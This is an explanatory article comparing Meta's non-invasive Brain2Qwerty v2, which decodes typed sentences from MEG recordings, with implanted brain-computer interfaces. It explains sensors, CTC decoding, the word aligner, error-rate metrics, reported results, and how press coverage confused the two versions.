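# Brain2Qwerty v2 compared with surgical brain implants such as Neuralink

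## How text is read from brain activity and how the result is scored

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands, text or speech. Researchers develop BCIs mainly for people who have lost speech or the use of their hands to a spinal cord injury, a brainstem stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. These people often think and understand language as well as before but have no fast way to express themselves.

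The BCIs with the best published results use an implant, which consists of electrodes that a surgeon places in or on the brain and the electronics that read them. University groups have run most of the typing and speech trials, and companies such as Neuralink and Paradromics want to turn implants into medical products. In June 2026 Meta presented Brain2Qwerty v2, which reconstructs typed sentences from magnetic recordings made outside the skull. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) described the system's accuracy as close to levels that only surgical techniques had reached, and some press coverage said that the gap with implants was closing. Judging that claim requires knowing what the sensors pick up and how researchers count mistakes.

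### What the sensors pick up

Active neurons produce brief electrical pulses (spikes), slower voltage changes in the surrounding tissue, and very weak magnetic fields. A sensor's location mostly determines which of these it can detect.

Intracortical electrodes enter the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and sit close enough to individual neurons to record their spikes. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) rates the spatial and temporal resolution of these electrodes as the highest available in human BCIs. A classic Utah array has up to 96 of them, while Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 spread over 64 flexible threads. Their drawbacks are that they require surgery, cover only a small area, and can lose signal quality over months or years as the tissue reacts and electrodes fail.

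Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that lie on the brain's surface. It covers more cortex without penetrating it, but cannot separate single neurons. Each contact records the pooled activity of a large population of neurons, spread across several cubic millimetres of tissue according to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), the method behind Brain2Qwerty v2, records magnetic fields from sensors around the head. Both track brain activity millisecond by millisecond, so they lose little timing precision compared with implants, but their signals are weaker and less spatially detailed.

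Much of that loss comes from distance alone. In the simplest model, which *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings* sets out, a point current *I* in tissue of uniform conductivity σ produces at distance *r* the voltage

V = I / (4πσr).

Under this formula, an electrode 0.1 mm from the source picks up 200 times as much voltage as one 20 mm away. Real signals fade faster because current that leaves a neuron at one point re-enters it at another, and the two contributions nearly cancel when measured from far away. A distant sensor therefore detects only activity that thousands of neurons produce together.

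The skull's high electrical resistance weakens the voltages that EEG measures and blurs their pattern across the scalp, as Seedat, St. Pier and colleagues (2024) explain in *Simultaneous whole-head electrophysiological recordings using EEG and OPM-MEG*. Nearby muscles add interference. According to a 2026 review for clinicians, *Brain-computer interface*, implanted sensors have roughly 100 times the signal-to-noise ratio of scalp EEG.

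Magnetic fields pass through the skull with little distortion, which is the main advantage of MEG over EEG. *Noise Optimization of Basic Signal Component Extraction for Cryogenic and On-Scalp Magnetoencephalography* (McPherson, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 10 femtotesla to 1 picotesla for the brain's fields. The Earth's field is tens of millions of times stronger than the top of that range, so MEG scanners are kept in magnetically shielded rooms. Conventional MEG sensors need cooling with liquid helium, and the insulation keeps them about 18 mm from the surface of the helmet. Fine spatial detail fades fastest with distance, so two different patterns of activity in the cortex can look alike at the sensors. The smallest source that researchers usually model is the combined activity of 10,000 to 50,000 neurons.

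Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two outside methods in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, the paper on the first Brain2Qwerty, by giving volunteers the same typing task under EEG and under MEG. The decoder got 67% of characters wrong with EEG and 32% with MEG. The skull explains only part of this difference, because the EEG cap had 64 channels while the MEG scanner had 306, and only five people took part in both.

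### Why decoders rely on movement

These systems decode what a person types, or tries to type or say, not passing thoughts. This is partly because the brain areas that control movement contain distinct, though overlapping, patterns for the lips, tongue, jaw, larynx and fingers. Keystrokes and speech sounds also come from a small set and happen at definite moments, so researchers can label thousands of examples and train software on them.

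Paralysis often cuts the connection between the brain and the muscles but leaves brain activity largely intact. When a paralysed person tries to press a key or say a word, the motor areas still produce a usable pattern of activity, even if nothing moves. Researchers call such an effort attempted movement or attempted speech. For instance, the implant in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) works from attempted finger movements alone.

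Imagined speech is harder to decode. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) defines it as imagining speech without trying to articulate it, and describes its signals as often less distinct and less tightly timed than those of speech aloud. Imagined speech also leaves no sound to check the decoder against. However, *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) discusses recordings from the motor cortex of four people in which inner speech produced word patterns that were weaker than those of attempted speech but related to them. A separate component of the activity, linked to the intention to move, helped to tell the two apart.

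The first Brain2Qwerty also depended on movement, although its sensors covered the whole head. Lévy and colleagues found that its wrong letters tended to be next to the correct ones on the keyboard. When they sorted the network's internal representations of the keys into two groups, one contained the left-hand keys and the other the right-hand keys. Mistaking a key for its neighbour is an error that comes from decoding finger movements. A system that decoded meaning would be more likely to confuse "doctor" with "nurse".

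Decoders have come closer to recovering meaning with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe some that recover the gist of stories, but these need long recordings, rely heavily on a language model, and are too slow for conversation.

### From signal to sentence

Most text BCIs work in two main stages. First, a neural network called an encoder turns the recorded signal into probabilities for characters or phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language). A language model then corrects the encoder's output, using estimates of how likely different sequences of characters or words are.

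The encoder has to work out where each character begins and ends. In the first Brain2Qwerty, the keyboard supplied the timing, and the encoder received half a second of signal around each keystroke. This timing is missing when a paralysed person can't press the keys. A common solution is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which the encoder assigns a probability to every character and to a blank at each short time step. Software then merges repeated characters and drops the blanks, so that "n n – o o – t" and "n – o – – t t" both become "not" (each dash is a blank). Training raises the combined probability of all the sequences that reduce to the correct text, so nobody has to mark when each letter occurs.

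The language model enters through a weighted sum. For each candidate character the software computes something like

score = log p(character, given the signal) + α · log p(character, given the preceding text),

where α sets how much the language model counts. Suppose the text so far is "please do no", and the encoder gives "f" a probability of 50% and "t" 40%. If the language model gives "f" 0.1% and "t" 60%, then with α = 1 the letter "t" wins easily, although the brain signal favoured "f". In practice the software keeps a number of candidate sentences open and picks the best at the end.

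Lévy and colleagues give examples of good and bad results. One volunteer had to type the Spanish for "the benefit outweighs the risks". The first stage of the network produced "EL GEFEDISIO SUIERA NOA RIESTII". The next stage, which uses the context of the sentence, improved this to "EL GENEFICON CUPERA LOS RIESGOO", and the language model corrected it to "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS". With EEG, which gave a much poorer signal, another sentence was decoded as "LA DECLARADA DE LOS CELOS ERAN A LOS ACTOS", which is made up of real Spanish words but bears almost no relation to the original.

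Clean spelling is therefore weak evidence that the decoder recovered anything from the brain. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that language models can mask neural decoding errors with plausible continuations, and ask for tests that separate the language model's contribution from that of the brain signal. The most direct test is to switch off the language model and score the output again.

### Counting errors and speed

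Word error rate (WER) is the standard measure of accuracy. Researchers align the output with the intended sentence, find the smallest number of word changes that would turn one into the other, and divide:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words intended.

Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation in characters. Word accuracy is 100% minus the WER.

In an invented example, the correct sentence is "please do not call my sister today" and the decoder produces "please do call my older brother today". The decoder has dropped "not" (a deletion), added "older" (an insertion) and replaced "sister" with "brother" (a substitution). That is 3 errors in 7 words, a word error rate (WER) of 43%. The character error rate (CER) counts the same mistakes by character, including spaces. Dropping "not" and its space is 4 deletions, adding "older" and its space is 6 insertions, and changing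 "sister" to "brother" is 3 substitutions and 1 insertion. That is 14 errors in 34 characters, a CER of 41%.

The table sets this output beside two with bad spelling.

| Output | Word errors | WER | Character errors | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please do call my older brother today | 3 of 7 | 43% | 14 of 34 | 41% |
| please do nof call my sistwr today | 2 of 7 | 29% | 2 of 34 | 6% |
| pleasr dp nof cakl mu sistwr todat | 7 of 7 | 100% | 7 of 34 | 21% |

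The fluent sentence scores worse than the lightly garbled one on both measures, as it should, because a carer who acted on the fluent sentence would phone the wrong person, against the user's wishes. In the last row, every word contains a mistake, so the WER is 100%, but the CER is half that of the fluent sentence, and most readers could work out the message. A CER from one study therefore cannot be compared with a WER from another, even for two versions of the same system.

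Neither measure accounts for meaning. Omitting "not" raises the WER as much as omitting "please", and it raises the CER less because it removes 4 characters, including a space, rather than 7. Inserted words can also raise the WER above 100%. For example, if the intended text is "yes" and the output is "yes I am", the WER is 200%.

The error rate also depends on how it is averaged. If a three-word sentence and a twelve-word sentence each contain one word error, the average of the two sentence error rates is 21%, while pooling all the words gives 2/15, or 13%.

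Speed is usually given in words per minute (wpm). Typing studies often count every five characters as one word, regardless of actual word length, so Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* gives one participant's speed as 110 characters or 22 words a minute. Some figures describe the person's typing speed rather than the decoder's. The healthy volunteers studied by Lévy and colleagues typed 152 characters a minute on a keyboard, about 30 wpm, but the decoder produced no text until the sentence was over.

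Calculating any of these error rates requires knowing the intended sentence, so most trials use a copy task, in which the participant reproduces a sentence that the researchers supply. In free use, only the user knows the intended message, so researchers have to ask them whether the text is right. Free use also involves work that a copy task leaves out, such as deciding what to say, starting the system and correcting its mistakes. A good copy score is a reasonable sign that free use could work, but it does not measure performance in free use.

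### Questions to put to a reported score

He et al. list a word error rate (WER) of about 3% from 2020, lower than many later results. That was the result for the best of four participants, all of whom could speak. They read aloud from a fixed set of 50 sentences, and the researchers decoded the recordings afterwards. Even if the figure is correct, it is little guide to how well decoding would work for a paralysed person who wants to chat. Readers can find most differences of this kind by asking six questions about each result.

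- Who were the participants? Healthy volunteers can supply clean, well-timed training data that a paralysed user may be unable to provide.
- What did they physically do? Pressing real keys, speaking aloud, attempting to speak and imagining speech are different tasks for the brain, and success at one does not carry over automatically to another.
- Was the decoding live? In live decoding the user sees the output during use. The term "real-time" is looser. Meta calls Brain2Qwerty v2 capable of real-time sentence decoding, whereas The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reported that it cannot work in real time. Software that can keep up with a stream of data is not the same thing as a person reading their own words as they appear.
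- How large was the vocabulary? Choosing among 50 known sentences is far easier than producing any sentence in the language. It also matters whether the test sentences had already appeared in the training data.
- How much calibration did each user need? Calibration is the recording a user must provide before the decoder works for them. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, recorded each of their nine participants for ten hours. Implants have a recurring cost too, since decoders that use spikes typically need frequent recalibration, according to *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface*.
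- Is the figure an average or a best case? Meta gives Brain2Qwerty v2 a word accuracy of 61% on average and 78% for the best participant, which correspond to WERs of 39% and 22%. Many implant trials have only one or two participants, so their "average" may describe a single person.

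## How Brain2Qwerty v2 turns magnetic recordings into sentences

Brain2Qwerty v2 has a third module, called the aligner, between the encoder and the language model. It groups the encoder's characters into words and converts each word into the numerical form the language model uses internally.

### Recording people as they type

Zhang and colleagues trained the system on about 22,000 sentences typed by nine healthy volunteers, who each spent ten hours in the MEG scanner. The volunteers heard a sentence, paused briefly, and typed it from memory without seeing the text on a screen, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. Over the 90 hours, each sentence took about 15 seconds on average, including the listening and the pause. The recordings were made in San Sebastián, Spain, according to The Next Web, but the sentences were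 in English, according to *Text Without Typing*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch.

Hiding the typed text keeps the brain's response to letters on a screen out of the recording. The team took similar care with the first version, in which a small square in the centre of the screen rotated slightly at each keystroke so that volunteers kept their eyes on one spot (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*). Volunteers typed on a custom keyboard with non-magnetic silver springs, because the metal and electronics in an ordinary keyboard distort MEG recordings.

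The brain activity that remains in the v2 recordings comes mostly from moving the fingers. The Decoder reports that the measurable signal came mainly from the motor cortex. Each recording is paired with a known sentence, which serves as the correct answer during training.

### Doing without keystroke times

The first Brain2Qwerty relied on the time of every key press to select half-second windows of the magnetic recording, from 200 milliseconds before each press to 300 milliseconds after. A convolutional neural network, which slides small pattern detectors along the signal, processed each window and included an adjustment layer for each participant. A transformer, a network that relates every part of a sequence to every other part, then used the context of the whole sentence.

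This made the task easier because the software received one window per key press, so it never had to work out how many characters the sentence contained. The windows also captured more than the planning of the movement, since three fifths of each window came after the press, when the brain was sensing the finger hit the key. A paralysed person who only attempts to type would not produce that part of the signal.

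The volunteers typed a character roughly every 0.4 seconds, so consecutive half-second windows usually overlapped. A network could use the overlap to work out the typing rhythm, then guess letters from that rhythm rather than from brain activity that distinguishes one key from another. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested this by replacing the MEG data with synthetic signals that had the same window structure. Accuracy on the test data, with every character given equal weight, fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, where chance was 3.45%. Timing therefore provided a little information about the letters, but it can't account for the first version's performance.

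Version 2 has to find the characters in a continuous stretch of signal without being given the keystroke times. *Text Without Typing* describes the encoder as a convolutional network followed by a conformer, a design that combines convolution with the attention mechanism of a transformer. Convolution picks up short patterns, such as the activity around a single finger movement. Attention lets the network use all the other moments in the signal to interpret each one, giving the most weight to the most helpful. Engineers first built conformers for speech recognition, where the problem is much the same because letters or sounds must be found in a continuous signal. *MEGConformer* (2025) applies a conformer to MEG recordings to classify speech and phonemes.

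Attention also means the encoder can learn some spelling patterns. If "th" often precedes "e" in the training sentences, the network can use this when the signal for "e" is weak. Even the encoder's raw output may therefore partly reflect the statistics of English.

*Text Without Typing* says that the encoder learned by reducing the difference between the characters it produced and the correct ones. That description fits connectionist temporal classification (CTC). A small invented example shows how CTC training gets by without the keystroke times. Suppose that someone typed "no", that the recording has only three time steps, and that the encoder assigns these probabilities:

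| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| o | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| blank | 30% | 40% | 20% |

Five sequences reduce to "no" once the software has merged repeats and dropped blanks. Multiplying the probabilities along each one gives:

- n n o: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 12.6%
- n o o: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 12.6%
- – n o: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 6.3%
- n – o: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 16.8%
- n o –: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3.6%

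The total is 51.9%, and training adjusts the network to raise it. Whether the "o" came at the second step or the third doesn't matter, because both possibilities count towards the total. Real recordings have far more steps, so an efficient algorithm adds up the probabilities of the sequences without listing them. Double letters need a blank between them, as in "t – t", because "t t" merges into one "t".

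An encoder that has to find the characters itself can make a new kind of mistake, by missing a character or adding one. If it misses a space, two words run together, and if it adds one, a word can split in two.

Even with this change, the system does not work in real time. The Next Web reported that the models produce nothing until the typing session is over, although The Decoder describes the change as removing a key barrier to real-time use.

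Zhang and colleagues trained the system on all nine volunteers together, which worked much better than training a separate system for each person. *Text Without Typing* describes this as surprising, since developers of brain-computer prostheses have often trained models for a single user. The first version had already partly taken this approach, using a common network with an adjustment layer for each participant.

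### From characters to words

Suppose the intended sentence is "the letters from my sister were lost" and the encoder produces "the lettrrs feom my sister wete lost". (This example is also invented, but it has the typical kind of error, in which a letter is replaced by one next to it on the keyboard.) A language model could try to repair this text directly, but the text contains only the encoder's first choice for each character. If "r" was a close second to "t" in "wete", the text doesn't show it.

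The aligner gives the language model a second input derived from the same signal. It works on embeddings, the long lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent something. In a language model, words used in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. The encoder also produces an embedding for each character it detects, but these come from brain signals, and the language model can't use them directly.

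According to *Text Without Typing*, the aligner first passes the character embeddings through a simple neural network. It then groups them into words, using the spaces that the encoder predicted, and averages each group to get one embedding per word. The average does not depend on the order of the letters, but each character embedding has already passed through the conformer and can carry information about its neighbours.

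During training, the aligner learns to make each word embedding more similar to the language model's own embedding of the correct word, and less similar to its embeddings of other words. Researchers call this contrastive learning. A common formula for the quantity to be reduced is

loss = −log [ exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ)) ],

where s₁ is the similarity to the correct word, s₂ to sₙ are the similarities to the other words, and τ controls how sharply the formula separates them. Take a brain-derived embedding for "sister" with a similarity of 0.5 to "sister", 0.3 to "brother" and 0.1 to "letter". With τ = 0.1, the fraction in brackets comes to 87%. Training would try to bring it closer to 100%.

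The aligner learns to match only words that the encoder has spelled correctly. In the example above, these are four of the seven words ("the", "my", "sister" and "lost"). This presumably prevents mismatches in training, since a misplaced space would pair a piece of signal with the wrong word. It also means the aligner depends on the encoder already being fairly good.

Matching brain signals to word embeddings predates Brain2Qwerty v2. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with the Brain2Qwerty group, decoded words from MEG and EEG. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which describes a contest in decoding speech from MEG, uses that team's model as a reference. For one listener with a large amount of recorded data, the model ranked the correct word first among 50 candidates 26% of the time (2% by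 chance) and in the top ten 73% of the time (20% by chance).

These figures come from people listening to stories, so they don't carry over directly to typing. They do suggest that v2 keeps the characters as well as the word embeddings because word-level matching recovers real information, but too little to produce text on its own.

*Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) identifies one reason, again in listening data. A word's score can rise reliably when the person hears that word but still stay below the scores of competing words. For this reason, some words in its tests never reached the top ten, although their scores were informative. Brain2Qwerty v2 passes the embeddings to the language model without having to pick the highest-scoring word first, and the language model uses them together with the spelling and the rest of the sentence.

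### From words to a sentence

The language model is Qwen3-4B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with about four billion adjustable numbers (parameters). It takes the encoder's characters and the aligner's word embeddings and produces the corrected sentence.

An off-the-shelf language model has not been trained on embeddings made from brain signals or on the mistakes the encoder tends to make. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it, training it further on examples of the task. This can teach it, for instance, that "feom" is more likely to stand for "from" than for "foam", because "e" and "r" are next to each other on the keyboard.

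Retraining all four billion parameters on a few thousand sentences per person would be expensive and could easily lead the model to memorise them. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA leaves each large table of parameters *W* unchanged and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + BA,

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* a short, wide one. If *W* has 2,500 rows and 2,500 columns, it contains 6.25 million numbers. With *B* eight columns wide and *A* eight rows high, the correction needs only 40,000 numbers, or 0.64% as many. (These sizes are for illustration.) Such a set of corrections is called an adapter.

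The team trained one adapter for each of the nine volunteers and then averaged the adapters. *Text Without Typing* gives no reason for the averaging, but it probably partly cancels out the quirks of each person's data while keeping corrections that help with everyone's. It also leaves one language model for all nine people.

The first version used a much simpler language model, which estimated the likelihood of nine-character sequences from the Spanish Wikipedia. In the sentence about the letters, suppose the brain signal leaves it unclear whether the verb is "was" or "were". After "the letters from my sister w", a nine-character model predicts the next letter from "sister w" alone, so it would wrongly rate "was" as more likely. Qwen3 uses the whole sentence, so it can match the verb to "letters".

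Because v2 can use the context of a whole sentence, it can also produce a sentence that the participant never typed. It therefore gets more characters wrong than its encoder does alone, although it gets fewer words wrong.

InfoQ's *Meta's Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Brain2Qwerty Achieves 61% Accuracy* (2026) mentions that the system can also correct the typist's own spelling mistakes. This would make sense for a model trained to produce the correct sentence whatever the person typed. However, the article presents results from the first version as v2's, so this may describe the older system.

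### What changed from the first version

The two versions differ in both their data and their software. The table covers only the MEG part of the first study, which also included separate EEG recordings.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19 analysed | 9 |
| Recording per person | about 1 hour | about 10 hours |
| Sentences in total | 5,100 | 22,000 |
| Language | Spanish | English |
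| How the sentence was given | on screen, word by word | by ear |
| Keystroke times | required | not used |
| Encoder | convolutional network and transformer | convolutional network and conformer |
| Word-level module | none | aligner |
| Language model | nine-character statistics | fine-tuned Qwen3-4B |

Press reports often mix up the two versions. The Next Web wrote that the current design needs to know when the user presses each key, but only the first version did. In their reports on v2, The Next Web and InfoQ both gave character error rates of 29% for MEG and 65% for EEG. Those are the first version's published results, and v2 used only MEG. *Text Without Typing* compares v2's word error rate of 39% with 43% for "v1", but The Decoder explains that the 43% came from correcting v2's encoder output with v1's method. The comparison therefore shows the effect of changing the language model,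 not how the complete first system would have performed on the new recordings.

It is hard to say how much of the progress came from the design and how much from the data. InfoQ quotes Tory Green, co-founder of the computing company io.net, attributing almost all of the improvement to ten times more training data. According to The Decoder, the researchers say that decoding without keystroke times works only because the new dataset has ten times more recordings per person and far more varied sentences, which supports Green on the importance of data. But v2 also does a harder task than its predecessor, in a different language and with different volunteers, so comparing the two headline scores can't separate the effects of design and data.

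Meta released the training code for both versions, but its Spanish partner, the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language (BCBL), released the recordings for the first version only. BCBL's dataset, *DECOMEG*, contains the data from the 35 Spanish typists. Other groups can use it to retrain the first system and try the newer code on the older recordings, but they can't reproduce v2's result without the English recordings.

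### Tuning the system with AI agents

Some of the improvements to v2 came from AI agents, programs that can write code, run it and act on the results. The Decoder reports that the team gave three independent agents, based on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, the goal of lowering the error rate. The agents changed the code and ran experiments without a person directing each step.

The agents found several changes that helped with all participants:

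- Label smoothing makes the training targets less absolute. Rather than aiming for 100% probability on the correct answer, the model might aim for 90% and spread the remaining 10% over the alternatives. This discourages overconfidence, which is useful when the input is as noisy as MEG.
- Modality dropout hides one type of input at random during training, so that the model can't rely on that type alone. In v2 the obvious candidates are the characters and the word embeddings. If the characters are usually the easier guide, a model trained without dropout might ignore the embeddings.
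- Shorter prompts cut down the text that accompanies the input to the language model.

Together, these techniques beat a standard optimisation method by a clear margin. Such methods typically search through settings that a person has listed in advance, whereas the agents could alter the code itself, which gave them more options. The agents found which known techniques worked for this problem, including label smoothing, which machine-learning engineers already used widely.

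Anyone who keeps tuning a system against the same score will eventually find some changes that suit that data by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation here because the changes helped all the participants, but a test on new volunteers would be stronger evidence.

The agents did badly when the researchers gave them a more open-ended task. They changed the code extensively, and most of the resulting computing jobs crashed. The team concluded that human research remained critical for now. That is a fair conclusion from how Claude Opus 4.6 performed in this set-up, but it does not establish a lasting limit on what AI agents can do. Meta's engineers chose the training configurations for the final system by hand.

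## What the Brain2Qwerty v2 experiment found and how firm it is

Across the nine volunteers, Brain2Qwerty v2 had an average word error rate (WER) of 39%, or between two and three mistakes in a seven-word sentence. The best volunteer had a WER of 22%, or about one and a half mistakes in a sentence of that length.

### Differences between the volunteers

Even the best volunteer's results varied a lot from sentence to sentence. According to The Decoder, the system got 28% of that person's sentences completely right, and 47% had at most one wrong word. The other 53% had two or more.

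Meta's own descriptions give a higher share. The abstract by Zhang and colleagues says half had at most one error, which is a fair rounding of 47%. Meta's announcement says "more than half", which is wrong if the 47% is right. The difference is small, but the announcement is the version most journalists read.

*Text Without Typing* gives results for the median volunteer, the fifth most accurate of the nine. When the team trained a separate system on each person's ten hours, the median WER was 66.5%. Training on all 90 hours reduced it to 47.8%. For each volunteer, eight ninths of the pooled data came from other people, so their recordings clearly helped. But the pool also included each volunteer's own recordings, so the comparison doesn't show how well the system would work for someone new.

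The median word error rate of 47.8% is hard to reconcile with the mean of 39%. For nine volunteers to average 39%, their rates must add up to about 351. If the median is 47.8%, five of them have rates at least that high, which account for at least 239 of the total and leave the other four with an average of 28% at most. This is possible, but it would mean that the volunteers fell into two quite separate groups, and that the system got nearly half the words wrong, or more, for most of them.

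Another possible explanation is that the pooling test used an earlier stage of the system, before the final language model. The mean WER was higher at those stages, so a median of 47.8% would not be surprising. *Text Without Typing* doesn't specify the stage. The drop of almost 19 points is meaningful either way, because both medians come from the same comparison, but the 47.8% doesn't show that the 39% is wrong.

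### What each stage contributed

Zhang and colleagues also scored the encoder's raw output, and the same output after correction by an n-gram model, the simple letter-sequence model from the first version. The Decoder gives the averages:

| System | WER | Character error rate (CER) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder and n-gram model | 43% | 26% |
| Full v2 system | 39% | 31% |

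The first row is the most important evidence that the system reads something from the brain, because the encoder got 45% of words right without a separate language model. That is more than its character error rate (CER) of 28% would suggest. If the errors were random, a five-letter word would come out intact only 19% of the time (0.72⁵), and a three-letter word 37% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster, leaving some words or whole sentences nearly clean and others badly garbled.

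In a sentence of seven words and 33 characters, the n-gram model removes less than one wrong character on average, but this fixes almost one whole word because nearly correct words are easy to repair. Compared with the n-gram model, the full system gets about one more word right in every four such sentences, but it also gets between one and two more characters wrong per sentence.

Character accuracy gets worse because the final language model, Qwen3, has learned to write fluent sentences even when the signal doesn't support them. The Decoder gives an example from the volunteer with the worst results, in which the system turned "cars are not allowed on this road" into "had she not fallen down the stairs". Only "not" is correct, so six of the seven words are wrong (a WER of 86%), as are 18 of the 33 characters (55%).

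Word error rate (WER) counts a misspelled word as one error, however many of its letters are correct. If a language model replaces that word with a completely different wrong word, WER stays the same, but character error rate (CER) rises because the correct letters are lost.

The team considers words and meaning more relevant than characters because communication depends on meaning. The full system also did best on the team's semantic error rate, which measures how far the output drifts from the intended meaning. This is a reasonable way to judge the average sentence. But a reader can see that "allpwed" is a mistake for "allowed", while a carer who reads "had she not fallen down the stairs" has no sign that the system has failed. The n-gram model makes fewer such errors because it corrects only a few letters at a time.

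Qwen3's gain appears to come more from the word embeddings that the aligner derives from the brain signal than from Qwen3's ability to correct text. The evidence is an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system to see how much it matters. *Myovox* (Madishetty, 2026), a report on decoding speech from the facial muscles, describes a version of v2 in which Qwen3 received only the encoder's characters, without the word embeddings. This version improved on the encoder by about six points, which implies a WER of about 49%. The full system's WER is 39%, about ten points lower.

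The n-gram model, at 43%, also beats the text-only version of Qwen3. This is probably because the n-gram model can use the probabilities the encoder gives to several letters, while the text-only Qwen3 receives only the most probable letter. A more powerful language model is therefore of limited use unless it also gets more information from the brain. Madishetty reports that Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the encoder largely determines the final result.

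### Comparisons with earlier systems

Press reports give different figures for the first version's accuracy. *Text Without Typing* gives a WER of 43%, which is the n-gram result in the table above and comes from the new recordings. The Next Web reports a word accuracy of around 48%, or a WER of about 52%. InfoQ describes the new WER as nearly twice as good as the old one, which would put the old one near 78%.

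The Next Web and InfoQ don't explain their figures, and Madishetty notes that the first version reported only a character error rate. Neither outlet's figure is a sound basis for measuring progress.

The first version's character error rates also come in two sets. The 2025 preprint by Lévy and colleagues gave 32% for MEG and 67% for EEG. Most press coverage gives 29% and 65%, which The Decoder reports alongside the study's publication in *Nature Neuroscience*. The journal article appeared in June 2026, the same month as v2, which helps explain why some reports present the first version's numbers as v2's.

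The first version had a character error rate of 29% with MEG. The rate for v2 is similar, at 31%, or 26% when the n-gram model corrects the output. This comparison understates the progress, because v2 worked without keystroke times, but it suggests that accuracy did not rise from almost nothing to 61%.

That impression comes largely from Meta's announcement, which contrasts the 61% with a word accuracy of 8% for "other non-invasive methods". Meta names no source for the 8%, but it almost certainly comes from a functional MRI study. The Decoder reports that Zhang and colleagues compare their result with an earlier fMRI study that had a WER of 92% to 94%, and a WER of 92% corresponds to a word accuracy of 8%.

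The study that best fits this description is by Tang and colleagues, who in 2023 decoded stories that people were listening to. Their main obstacle, according to *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, was that each fMRI image reflects all the words heard over several seconds, so individual words cannot be decoded precisely. Tang and colleagues instead used the brain data to guide a language model towards text with a similar meaning.

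WER is a harsh measure for such a system. If the story contained "I went out while it was still dark" and the decoder produced "he left the house before sunrise", every word would count as wrong, even though the decoder kept much of the meaning. The participants in that study were also listening, not typing. The 8% is a real result, but for these two reasons the jump from 8% to 61% does not measure how much better v2 is at decoding typing. The gain from 57% to 61% over the n-gram method is a much fairer test of the new language stage, because both figures come from the same recordings.

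### Could the system be using timing instead of brain activity?

*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, by Dulhan Jayalath and Oiwi Parker Jones of the University of Oxford, showed that decoders in an influential line of research on heard speech had scored well for the wrong reasons. The paper examined the word-matching method from *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*.

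That method cuts a three-second window from the MEG recording at the start of each word, then gives all the windows in a sentence to the network together. Most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring windows share about 91% of their data. The network can line up the shared data to infer how long each word lasted, which helps it predict the word because "the" is usually much shorter than "yesterday".

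To find out how much this mattered, Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the brain recordings with artificial signals unrelated to the words, but kept the timing of the windows the same. The table shows how often the decoder picked the correct word out of 50, with every word given equal weight.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real MEG, all words decoded together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal, same overlap between windows | 22.0% |
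| Only the time between words | 22.9% |
| Real MEG, each word decoded separately | 9.5% |
| Artificial signal, no overlap | 5.8% |

The decoder did as well without brain data as with it. The researchers trained it on one person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech, but they found the same effect in 32 other people and in two other datasets. The contest result described earlier, in which a model of this type ranked the correct word first 26% of the time, may also owe much to timing, which makes it weaker evidence for word-level decoding.

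In the same control on the first Brain2Qwerty, accuracy fell from 34.9% to 6.8%. If the model had relied mainly on timing, accuracy would have barely changed, as happened with heard words. Typing rhythm is evidently a much weaker clue to which key someone pressed than duration is to which word someone heard.

(The 34.9% may look inconsistent with a CER of 29%, which implies that about 71% of characters were right. The control gives every character equal weight, so a rare letter such as "w" counts as much as "e". CER counts each letter as often as it occurs, and common letters dominate.)

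Nobody has published the same control for v2. The problem is less likely there because v2 has no keystroke windows, as Jayalath and Parker Jones point out. If the stretch of signal begins and ends with the typing, though, its length still indicates roughly how long the sentence is. This smaller clue might help the system choose between candidate sentences, but the encoder could not use it to work out which letters the sentence contains.

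The Oxford study also shows roughly how well a language model can do by guessing. The researchers used short requests that a patient might make, drawn from a 92-word vocabulary, and told the software how many words each sentence had. Under these very favourable conditions, a language model with no brain data had a WER of 73.8%, so it got about a quarter of the words right. When the researchers fed noise into the complete system, the WER was 97.1%. Brain2Qwerty v2 isn't limited to a small fixed vocabulary, and its encoder gets 45% of words right before Qwen3 is involved, so guessing by the language model can't explain that result.

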